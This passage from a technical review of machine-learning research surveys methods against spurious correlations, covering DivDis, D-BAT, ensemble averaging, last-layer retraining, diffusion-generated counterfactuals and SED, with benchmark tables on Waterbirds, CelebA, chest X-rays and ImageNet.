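DivDis was far ahead on most tasks, as expected against methods that need exceptions in the training data. On wavy hair it did worse than ordinary training, which already got 71.9% of the worst group right. Ordinary training had probably learned something about hair, and separating the features brought no benefit. Removing the label-share term lowered worst-group accuracy by about four to six points on birds, wavy hair, make-up and sentences, and made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

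The size of DivDis's lead on Waterbirds-CC depends on the baseline. A single ordinary network scored 7.0% in this comparison, but a pair of ordinary networks scored 34.8% in another of the paper's comparisons. DivDis beat both by at least 46 points.

Lee and colleagues also report that DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution beat two other methods that used 128 labels. One method added the labelled examples to the training set and trained in the ordinary way; these examples were all exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. The other, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trained an ordinary network and then retrained its last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. DivDis did better on both Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, even when the examples it used labels for were chosen at random.

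DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two trained heads, whereas the other two methods must learn from them how to recognise a bird without relying on its background. DivDis had already learned this with the help of the whole unlabelled validation set, which the other two did not use. The result shows that unlabelled images in which bird and background conflict can replace most of the labels, but not that DivDis would outperform the other two if a user had 128 labels and no unlabelled set.

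### Tuning without group labels

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ must be chosen, and methods for handling spurious features often depend on a validation set labeled for the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the weights on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which includes exceptions to the spurious correlation. Combinations with high average accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on the new distribution.

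DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% when its settings were chosen by average accuracy on the new distribution, and 85.6% when they were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on the examples a first network got wrong, scored 62.5% and 86.7% under the same two criteria. So DivDis gained little from using group labels to choose its settings, and with them it did no better than Just Train Twice.

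DivDis was insensitive to tuning on the hair-colour task in CelebA, but this was less valuable because no setting worked well. It scored 55.0% whether or not it was tuned with group labels, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with them and 40.6% without.

The finding may also not hold when the background and the label are completely correlated. In ordinary Waterbirds, a head that relies on the background misclassifies the images where the two don't match, which lowers its accuracy on the training distribution. Without such images, a head that relies on the background and one that relies on the bird score the same on that distribution, so training accuracy indicates only whether the penalty is too strong for a head to fit the labels.

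### Chest drains and tumours

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the chest X-rays in which a classifier can identify a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from the presence of a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had found that most images labelled as pneumothorax contain a drain, and that a classifier did far worse on those without one.

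The unlabelled set for this test had equal numbers of images with and without drains. The test also included pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images, to check whether the extra images alone would help.

| Method | AUC, all images | AUC, drain | AUC, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
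| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The improvement on patients without drains is small. The difference between the two groups shrank only from 0.187 to 0.165, so either the chosen head still relied heavily on drains or untreated cases were harder to classify for other reasons. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an earlier classifier for the same collection with an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, both higher than DivDis achieved. Balancing the unlabelled set also requires someone to know which images show a drain, and a user with that knowledge could address the problem more directly.

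DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the tumour images of Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues compared it with five other methods that use unlabelled images, the best of which, NoisyStudent, scored 86.7%. They took the scores for those five methods from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). That paper also reports a higher score, 91.4%, for SwAV, which first trains the network to group similar unlabelled images and only then uses the labels. The difference between SwAV and DivDis is within the variation between runs.

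DivDis had a harder task in one way, because its unlabelled images came from the benchmark's validation set, while the other methods trained on images from the test hospital. But SwAV has no diversity penalty. Sagawa and colleagues also raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0% just by randomly altering the training images, including their colours, which imitates differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Many methods can raise accuracy on this dataset, so a high score is weak evidence that the heads had separated a spurious feature from a core one.

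### When averaging works better than choosing

DivDis keeps one head and discards the rest, whereas practitioners usually average the models in an ensemble. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that averaging can help even when every model relies on spurious features, as long as the models rely on different ones.

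Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses the shape and the fur. The test photograph shows a dog with brown fur on grass.

| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
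| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models' outputs gives the correct prediction even though each model alone is wrong. The shape contributes to the same class in both models, while each spurious feature contributes to a different wrong class and loses half its weight in the average.

The same reasoning applies with more features. Suppose two models each use two core and three spurious features, with no overlap, and all features carry equal weight. One model is sure to be wrong when its three spurious features all indicate the same wrong class, because they outweigh its two core features. The average of the two models is wrong only if at least five of the six spurious features indicate the same wrong class. In a simulation where each spurious feature had a 90% chance of being reassigned to a random class, single models were 86.6% accurate and the average was 97.4% accurate.

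Lin and colleagues then tested this on digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch always matched the digit, and in testing each match broke with 80% probability. One network scored 49.3%, an average of two scored 56.0% and an average of 16 scored 64.9%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, leaving only one spurious feature, one network scored 27.9% and an average of 16 scored 27.8%.

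Both sets of digits have complete correlation, so complete correlation alone does not make averaging fail. Averaging helps only if there are several spurious features that fail in different ways. If every network relies on the same background, as in the ordinary ensembles that Shah and colleagues tested, averaging cannot reduce its influence.

Averaging also fails for the pair of heads that DivDis tries to produce, where one uses only the animal and the other only the background. With just two labels, the average for a cow on sand follows whichever head is more confident. If the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 and the background head gives it 0.02, the average is 0.46 and the answer is "camel". In the theory of Lin and colleagues, averaging a good model with one that has learned no core feature can be worse than using the good model alone. Averaging can do more harm when a method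 separates the two features better.

Averaging has worked better on natural images, which may have many spurious features. Lin and colleagues studied CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, before and after further training on ImageNet. Across five altered versions of ImageNet, the original network averaged 58.1% accuracy and the further-trained one 53.8%, but a network built by averaging their weights reached 63.0%. It correctly classified a substantial number of images that both of the others had misclassified.

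Averaging can also succeed with a diversity penalty if every member can learn the core feature. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, froze an ordinary network's extractor and trained 15 classifiers on its features. Each classifier represents each class by one point, its prototype, and assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. A penalty keeps different classifiers' prototypes for the same class from pointing in similar directions, and each classifier trains on a different random sample.

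On ordinary Waterbirds, the average of the 15 classifiers reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%, up from 69.1% for the original network, and a better extractor raised it to 94.1%. But the classifiers were trained on labelled validation images, which include birds against the wrong background. DFR, which also retrains only the last layer on such images, scored 89.0% with the first extractor. Most of the gain on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from these labelled images, with the diverse prototypes adding about two points, compared with about eight on CelebA.

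Weighting each head by its accuracy is a compromise between choosing one head and averaging them all. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) proposes HyRe, which gives each head a weight proportional to *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few labelled examples. If the background head mislabels three photographs of cows on sand and the animal head gets all three right, the animal head's weight becomes 95%. With no labels, HyRe weights all heads equally, and with many it approaches choosing the best head.

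The main tests of HyRe used reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The heads had no diversity penalty and differed only because each included a fixed random network. On RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons, the original model was 88.4% accurate and the plain average of 100 heads was 87.1% accurate. HyRe scored 86.5% with one label for each type of comparison, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights, found using the test answers, would have given 93.1%. On four datasets with natural shifts, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras, reweighting was no better than plain averaging, perhaps because no head had learned what the new data required.

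## Independent tests of data, architecture and ensemble size, 2023–2024

Most of the evidence for D-BAT and DivDis came from the researchers who designed them, using networks and unlabelled sets they chose themselves. Benoit and colleagues ran the main outside test. They used the published code of both methods and varied the unlabelled images, the network, its pretraining and the number of models. They reported the best model each time (oracle selection), so a low score means that the method produced no good model, rather than that a good one was overlooked.

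D-BAT and DivDis differ in their order of training as well as in their penalties. To compare the penalties alone, Benoit and colleagues also built a sequential version of DivDis, which finishes training the first model before starting the second.

### A square with one true boundary

Their simplest task uses points in a square. In terms of the running example, the horizontal coordinate is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the vertical coordinate is positive for sand and negative for grass. The labelled points fill the lower right quarter (cows on grass) and the upper left quarter (camels on sand). The classifiers are straight lines through the centre. The true boundary is the vertical line, which separates the animals, but the first model has learned the horizontal line, which separates the backgrounds.

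A second line that fits the labelled points can't cut through either labelled quarter. It can lie anywhere between horizontal and vertical, passing through the upper right quarter (cows on sand) and the lower left quarter (camels on grass). The penalty and the unlabelled points determine where in this range it ends up.

At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabelled points lie in those two quarters. The first model labels the whole upper right quarter "camel". If the second model's line is tilted, the second model also labels the wedge between that line and the vertical axis "camel". D-BAT penalises this agreement, and only the vertical line leaves no wedge, so D-BAT finds the true boundary. DivDis instead requires the second model to agree with the first on half of the points, so the wedge has to cover half of each quarter. The resulting boundary is the diagonal, which blends both features and correctly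 classifies only 75% of points spread evenly over the square.

At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points fill all four quarters equally. A second model that fits the training labels agrees with the first on half of the points, so DivDis finds the vertical line rather than a wedge. D-BAT still penalises every agreement. If both models are completely confident, a single agreement makes the penalty infinite, and the best line is the horizontal one with its labels swapped, which gets every training point wrong.

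Between these two cases, let *m* be the mix rate. The second model agrees with the first on the share 1 − *m* of points that resemble the training data. To reach one half, DivDis needs it to agree on a further *m* − ½, which is a fraction (*m* − ½)/*m* of the conflicting points. A line tilted by an angle θ from the vertical cuts a triangle of area ½ tan θ from a quarter of area 1. Setting the two equal gives

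tan θ = (2*m* − 1)/*m*.

| Mix rate | Second boundary with D-BAT | Second boundary with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical (true) | 45° from the true boundary |
| 0.75 | Horizontal, labels swapped | 34° from the true boundary |
| 0.5 | Horizontal, labels swapped | Vertical (true) |

Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. The results matched the theory, except that D-BAT's line turned gradually as the mix rate fell instead of flipping abruptly. Small networks that can learn curved boundaries showed the same pattern. The original DivDis, which trains both heads together, found both the horizontal and the vertical line at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the vertical one at 1.

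The labels are swapped only when the penalty weight α is large enough to override the training labels, so it was important to check whether tuning α would prevent this on images.

### Digits and vehicles at different mix rates

For this test, Benoit and colleagues used a small LeNet network and the stacked images of digits and vehicles, with digit and vehicle completely correlated in the training data. They varied how often a 0 appeared with a truck, or a 1 with a car, in the unlabelled images. The test images were balanced.

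D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. A method could lose up to 30 points of accuracy away from its best mix rate. All the methods fell to chance accuracy as the mix rate approached 0, because the unlabelled images then contain no conflicts between digit and vehicle. Images of digits and clothing gave similar results.

These experiments used large penalty weights (5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis), but neither choosing the best weight for each mix rate using balanced validation images nor training more models removed the pattern.

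The effect was much weaker on the hair-colour task of CelebA-CC. The table gives average accuracy.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled set | D-BAT | DivDis, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method scores highest where the theory predicts, but the scores in the two upper rows differ by less than two points. DivDis did as well as D-BAT even at D-BAT's best mix rate. On these photographs, having some conflicts in the unlabelled set mattered far more than having the right number of them. Average accuracy may hide larger differences in the worst group.

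Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate, or combining the two penalties based on an estimate of that rate. Both are difficult without knowing what the spurious feature is, because measuring the mix rate means checking whether that feature conflicts with the label in a sample of images. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tried to solve this problem by having models disagree only on selected examples.

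### Many different models, none better than chance

Even with a suitable mix rate, diversity doesn't guarantee a good model. Suppose there are two labels and *N* unlabelled examples. Benoit and colleagues state a theorem that 2*N* − 1 models can all fit the training data while no two agree on more than half of the unlabelled examples and none gets more than half right.

With two unlabelled photographs, the theorem gives three models:

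| Model | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cow | Cow | 1 of 2 |
| B | Camel | Camel | 1 of 2 |
| C | Camel | Cow | 0 of 2 |

A and B disagree on both photographs, A and C agree only on the second, and B and C agree only on the first. Every pair therefore meets the theorem's diversity requirement, but the best model is only 50% accurate because the correct combination of answers is the only one missing from the table.

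For larger sets, the proof uses the Hadamard code, a list of 2*N* strings of *N* zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change the number of positions where any two differ, so a suitable set of flips turns one string into the correct labels. Each of the other 2*N* − 1 strings then differs from the correct labels in at least half of its positions. Such codes exist when *N* is a power of two, but not for every *N*. With three photographs, for instance, the theorem's formula gives five, but there can be at most four sets of answers if no two agree on more than one photograph.

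The theorem shows that a low penalty on agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Adding models does not solve this in principle, because 1,000 unlabelled photographs with two possible labels can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways. But the proof shows only that bad collections of models exist. It assumes that the models can give any answers on the unlabelled examples, and it does not establish which answers gradient descent will find.

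Benoit and colleagues separately tested whether the labels that diverse models give follow patterns that networks learn easily. They trained two new networks on a diverse model's labels, from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. The networks should agree often if the labels follow such a pattern. On Waterbirds, they agreed on 55% of images when the labels outside the training set were random, and on 84% when all the labels were correct. With labels from D-BAT and DivDis, they agreed on 89% and 91% respectively. The D-BAT and DivDis models had therefore found regular patterns, unlike most of the labelings that the theorem allows.

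The patterns were mostly the wrong ones. When the methods started from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet raised these figures to 59.1% and 81.3%, although the agreement between new networks changed little, to 86% for both methods. A network seems to need a tendency towards the right patterns as well as towards regular ones, and in this case pretraining supplied it.

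### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues trained both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining to see how much this choice matters. Four of the seven networks in the table below are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet's labels, and others with self-supervised methods, which need no labels. One of these methods, MAE, trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.

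The table shows seven of the ten combinations, with average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC. The scores are for D-BAT's second model and the better of two DivDis heads.

| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
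| ViT, none | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered scores by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. No network was best on both datasets. The ViT pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home, but with DivDis it did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC.

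ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict performance in these tests. The ViT pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy after further training, but it scored 12 to 32 points below the best network in the four comparisons. The ViT pretrained with DINO ranked third on ImageNet, and DivDis failed with it on both datasets.

Compared with ordinary training, the diversity penalty had very different effects on the two datasets. On Office-Home, replacing the ResNet-50 with the ViT, both pretrained with labels, raised accuracy under ordinary training by almost 18 points. D-BAT added only about three more points to the ViT and none to the ResNet-50, while DivDis lowered the accuracy of both. On Waterbirds-CC, the penalty more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50, but without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was still 25% or less with the penalty.

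These DivDis scores are lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported on Waterbirds-CC. Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's random alterations of the training images to make the comparison with D-BAT fair, and they used a different version of the images.

### Two models or ninety-six

Benoit and colleagues tried ensembles of two to five models, which bears on whether training more models can make up for choosing the second-best network.

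| Dataset and method | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

Adding models can't lower D-BAT's best score, because the earlier models don't change. On Waterbirds-CC, its third, fourth and fifth models each scored only about 45%. DivDis's accuracy on the same dataset dropped as the number of heads grew to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to minimise, and suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

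Teney and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021. When they increased the number of networks from 8 to 96 on the four-block images, the average accuracy of the best network for each block rose from 73.7% to 78.5%. Most of the gain came from the clothing block, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 71.7%.

One difference is that the four-block images have four known features and Waterbirds-CC has two, so a third model on Waterbirds-CC has no other known feature to find. Lee and colleagues' results support this explanation, because four DivDis heads did better than two on every block of the four-block images.

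The penalties also differ. Teney and colleagues needed many networks because several could satisfy the gradient penalty by using different pixels of the same block. Doing so does not satisfy a penalty that compares predictions.

When there are only two labels, a penalty on predictions gives a third model few ways to differ from the first two. If one model labels a cow on sand a camel and another labels it a cow, the third has to agree with one of them. When the first two are equally confident, D-BAT's averaged penalty is lowest if the third model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the penalty on that photograph no longer favours either feature. On photographs where the first two agree, such as cows on grass, the penalty still favours a confident prediction of the wrong label. This may be why the later models did worse on Waterbirds-CC. It does not explain the results on Office-Home,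 which has 65 labels and an unknown number of features.

### When the unlabelled set decides which network succeeds

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT by comparing a ResNet-18 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that isn't built to treat neighbouring pixels as related. The task was to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes, each made up of five arbitrarily chosen kinds of object.

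For each of two architectures, an MLP and a ResNet-18, they used as a spurious feature an alternative way of dividing the photographs into two classes that the architecture learns more readily than the true one. The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 photographs on which both spurious divisions match the true labels. When trained on these photographs in the ordinary way, each architecture tends to learn its own spurious division.

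The training set then stayed the same, but the unlabelled set of about 24,000 photographs had two versions. In the first, the MLP's favoured division contradicts the true label on every photograph, and the ResNet's contradicts it on half of them. The second version swaps these proportions between the two models.

| Unlabelled set | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's division is always wrong, the ResNet's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
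| The ResNet's division is always wrong, the MLP's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each architecture did well only when its own favoured feature had a mix rate of 1, the rate at which D-BAT works best, and was close to guessing when the rate was 0.5. A single mix rate therefore can't describe an unlabelled set, because D-BAT's performance depends on how often the true label conflicts with what the first model has learned, and that varies with the architecture.

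This setup was deliberately extreme. The test photographs followed the same rule as the unlabelled ones, so a second model could score well just by contradicting the first, and the 89.2% may overstate how well the MLP learned the true task. The contrast was smaller when a ViT replaced the MLP. On the unlabelled set that suited the ViT, it scored 76.4% and the ResNet scored 58.1%; on the other set, the ViT scored 68.1% and the ResNet 79.0%. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to show a similar dependence but did not test this.

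### Is the ignored feature missing or only unused?

A network that classifies birds by their background may have learned nothing about the birds, or it may compute useful information about them in its earlier layers but give it little weight in its last layer. In the second case, a diversity penalty only has to make the network use information it already computes, and pretraining could help by teaching the earlier layers to compute it.

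Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network on a small dataset balanced across groups. The new layer can reweight existing features but can't create new ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

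| Network | Waterbirds: before | After | CelebA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, exceptions in the training data | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained, no exceptions in the training data | 31.9% | 89.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| Not pretrained, exceptions in the training data | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

The second row is the most relevant to complete correlation. These networks saw no waterbirds on land until their last layer was replaced, yet the new layer recognised birds almost as well as in the first row. The networks could not have learned this from the small balanced set alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer of a Waterbirds network from scratch on such a set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

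Much of the information about birds seems to come from ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while one trained on Waterbirds without pretraining reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds has about 4,800 training pictures, which may be too few to learn about birds from scratch. This is consistent with both diversification methods failing on Waterbirds without pretraining. On CelebA, networks learned enough about hair without pretraining, but their training data included some blond men.

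Kirichenko and colleagues also studied complete correlation without pretraining, using images of digits stacked above other digits, clothing or vehicles. A ResNet-20 trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. With a new last layer, it did well on the lower digits and the clothing, but it may not have learned about them in training, because features for recognising one kind of shape can help with another. As a control, they trained a network on the upper digits alone and retrained its last layer to classify the lower pictures. The control network reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles.

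The network trained on the complete images clearly outperformed the control only on the lower digits, scoring about 99%. The two scored about the same on clothing and vehicles, so there is little sign that the network trained on complete images had learned anything about those features. The result for lower digits conflicts with Pagliardini and colleagues' experiment, in which a search inside a trained network found no sign that it used the lower digit. Their network may not have computed information about the lower digit, or the search may have missed it.

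The result changed when the upper digit matched the label on 99% of training images instead of all of them. A new last layer could then classify even the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* had tested only complete correlation, so its findings are compatible with these.

Theoretical work suggests why exceptions matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of the data, a network learns a spurious feature first if it is both common and stronger than the core feature. The network tends to ignore the core feature early in training, so it still gets any exceptions wrong, and correcting those errors pushes it to learn the core feature. If the correlation is complete, hardly any error remains to drive that learning.

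Later studies have narrowed the claims for last-layer retraining. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated reports that retraining helps even when the new examples are as unbalanced as the old ones. It varied the ratio of exceptions to typical examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, and found significant gains only when the retraining examples were better balanced than the original ones.

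At a given balance, retraining the last layer also gave worst-group accuracy similar to training the whole network on data with that balance. The unbalanced training had therefore done little damage to the earlier layers. But Hill and colleagues used pretrained networks and always included some exceptions, and a network is most likely to have learned both features under those conditions.

When the ignored feature is missing from the network, a diversity penalty can improve accuracy more than retraining the last layer. On the vehicles, the control network reached 61.4% after its last layer was retrained with DFR, and training on the complete images gave about the same result. D-BAT's second network, which was trained from random weights, reached 73.3%, and DivDis exceeded 75%. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and the DFR figure is for the worst group. DFR also used labelled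 images in which digit and vehicle conflict, while the other two methods used unlabelled ones.

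## Where the disagreement data come from and what training costs, 2023–2026

D-BAT and DivDis can separate the animal from the background only if the unlabelled set includes some cows on sand or camels on grass. Benoit and colleagues assembled the unlabelled images themselves, so they could set the mix rate. Anyone else has to find suitable images first, which is hard when they are rare and harder when nobody knows which feature is spurious. Since 2023, researchers have tried generating the images, choosing them from the training set, and making them by blurring training images.

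### Generating new combinations

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, proposed DiffDiv, which trains an image generator on the correlated training images and uses its output as the unlabelled set. The generator is a diffusion model. During training, the algorithm mixes an image *x* with random noise ε to get

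α*ₜ* *x* + σ*ₜ* ε,

where α*ₜ* = cos(π*t*/2) falls from 1 to 0 as *t* rises from 0 to 1, and σ*ₜ* sets the amount of noise. A network learns to estimate *x* from this mixture. To generate a new image, the algorithm starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at a time, in 250 steps.

A perfect generator trained on cows on grass and camels on sand would produce only those two combinations, so DiffDiv depends on the generator being imperfect. Scimeca and colleagues studied this with ColorDSprites, a collection of simple coloured shapes. In the generator's training images, each colour always appears with the same shape, size and orientation. They counted new combinations among the generated images using a nearly perfect classifier trained on the full collection, which includes every combination.

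Early in training, many of the generator's images show new combinations of features but do not look much like the data. Late in training, the generator reproduces the data almost perfectly, including the correlation, so new combinations become rare. Scimeca and colleagues call the period between these stages the originative interval. Images from this period look realistic, and some still combine features in new ways, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in training. A plausible reason is that the generator learns what colours and shapes look like before it learns which ones go together.

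The useful interval varies widely between datasets, from roughly 10 to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) for ColorDSprites to 450 to 800 for the face collection UTKFace and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. Counting new combinations requires a classifier trained on uncorrelated images. For users without such images, Scimeca and colleagues suggest training ensembles on images from several stages and choosing the stage that makes the ensemble most diverse with the smallest loss of accuracy. They found that diversity was similar across broad ranges, so the choice need not be exact.

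### How close generated images come to real ones

For the main comparison, Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks with 3,000 generated images as the unlabelled set, and compared them with ensembles that used real uncorrelated images. They tried five penalties. One is a version of DivDis's mutual information, and another rewards each network for the squared distance between its output and the ensemble's average, which Krogh and Vedelsby defined as ambiguity in 1995.

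The diversity of the ensembles' outputs was almost always within 5% of the level obtained with real images. The features the networks used differed more from those used with real images. In all three datasets, every ordinarily trained network relied mainly on the same feature. The table shows the share of networks that relied mainly on a different feature after training with a penalty.

| Dataset and usual feature | Best penalty, real images | Best penalty, generated images | DivDis penalty, real images | DivDis penalty, generated images |
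|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, colour | 16% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 14% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

With the best penalty for each type of image, generated images moved about two thirds as many networks away from the usual feature as real images did. Most networks still used that feature with either type, which again shows that networks can give different answers without using different features.

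These shares may overstate how many networks switched features, because Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the feature on whose test set it was most accurate, without requiring any minimum accuracy. A network that mostly guesses could therefore count as having switched. The penalties also made the networks worse at the original task. On CelebA, the penalty that switched 9% of the networks when used with generated images lowered their average accuracy on images like the training data from 85.7% to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on the previously ignored features rose in every experiment, but only by 0.45% to 8.16%.

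DiffDiv still needed some real uncorrelated images, because Scimeca and colleagues used them to tune the weight of each penalty. A user who has only the correlated training set would need another way to choose these weights. If the generated images have visible flaws, a network could also learn to recognise them as generated and disagree with the rest of the ensemble only on those images. Pagliardini and colleagues warned of the same failure with badly chosen unlabelled sets.

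### Choosing hard examples from the training set

ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and it is unclear what an unlabelled set that breaks its correlations would contain. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues therefore dropped the separate set in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024). Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's agreement penalty to the training photographs, with most weight on those that are hard for the ensemble to classify.

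Let ℓ*ₙ* be the ensemble's loss on photograph *n*, calculated from the average of its members' raw scores, and let ℓ̄ be the average of these losses over the current batch. The weight of the photograph is

*wₙ* = ℓ*ₙ* / ℓ̄²,

and the models minimise their ordinary loss plus λ times the average of *wₙ* · *A*, where *A* is D-BAT's agreement penalty for a pair of models. The algorithm treats *wₙ* as a constant when it computes gradients, so the models can't lower the penalty by changing the weights.

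Dividing by the square makes the average weight in a batch equal to 1/ℓ̄. The penalty is therefore weak at first, when the models get almost everything wrong and a high loss says little about a photograph. It grows as they improve. Here is an example with batches of four photographs:

| Stage | Losses | Average loss | Weights | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
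| Later in training | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 6.4 | 2 |

If the training set contains a few cows on sand and all the models rely on the background, these photographs will have the highest losses, so the penalty falls mainly where the two features conflict. If the correlation is complete, there are no such photographs. The hardest ones might then be those with an unclear background, such as dry grass that looks like sand, and disagreeing on them would not encourage the models to use the animal. The penalty would also keep growing as the models came to fit every photograph, with an average weight of 100 at an average loss of 0.01. SED therefore seems suited to training sets that contain some exceptions, rather than to the complete correlation that D-BAT and DivDis addressed.

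### Results on ImageNet and Waterbirds

Rubinstein and colleagues froze all but the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer and trained those two layers separately for each ensemble member. The table shows the accuracy of the members' averaged predictions. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because ordinary networks misclassify them, and ImageNet-R contains other renditions of the same kinds of object, such as comic-book drawings.

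| Ensemble | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| 5 models, ordinary training | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| 5 models, D-BAT penalty | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| 5 models, DivDis penalty | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| 5 models, SED | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| 50 models, ordinary training with varied settings | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| 50 models, SED | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% |

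SED gave the best averages on both altered datasets. The D-BAT and DivDis ensembles did worse than an ordinary ensemble on ImageNet-R, even though they used ImageNet-R images as their unlabelled set. This is a limited test of D-BAT because its models were trained at the same time on frozen features, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues trained complete networks one after another.

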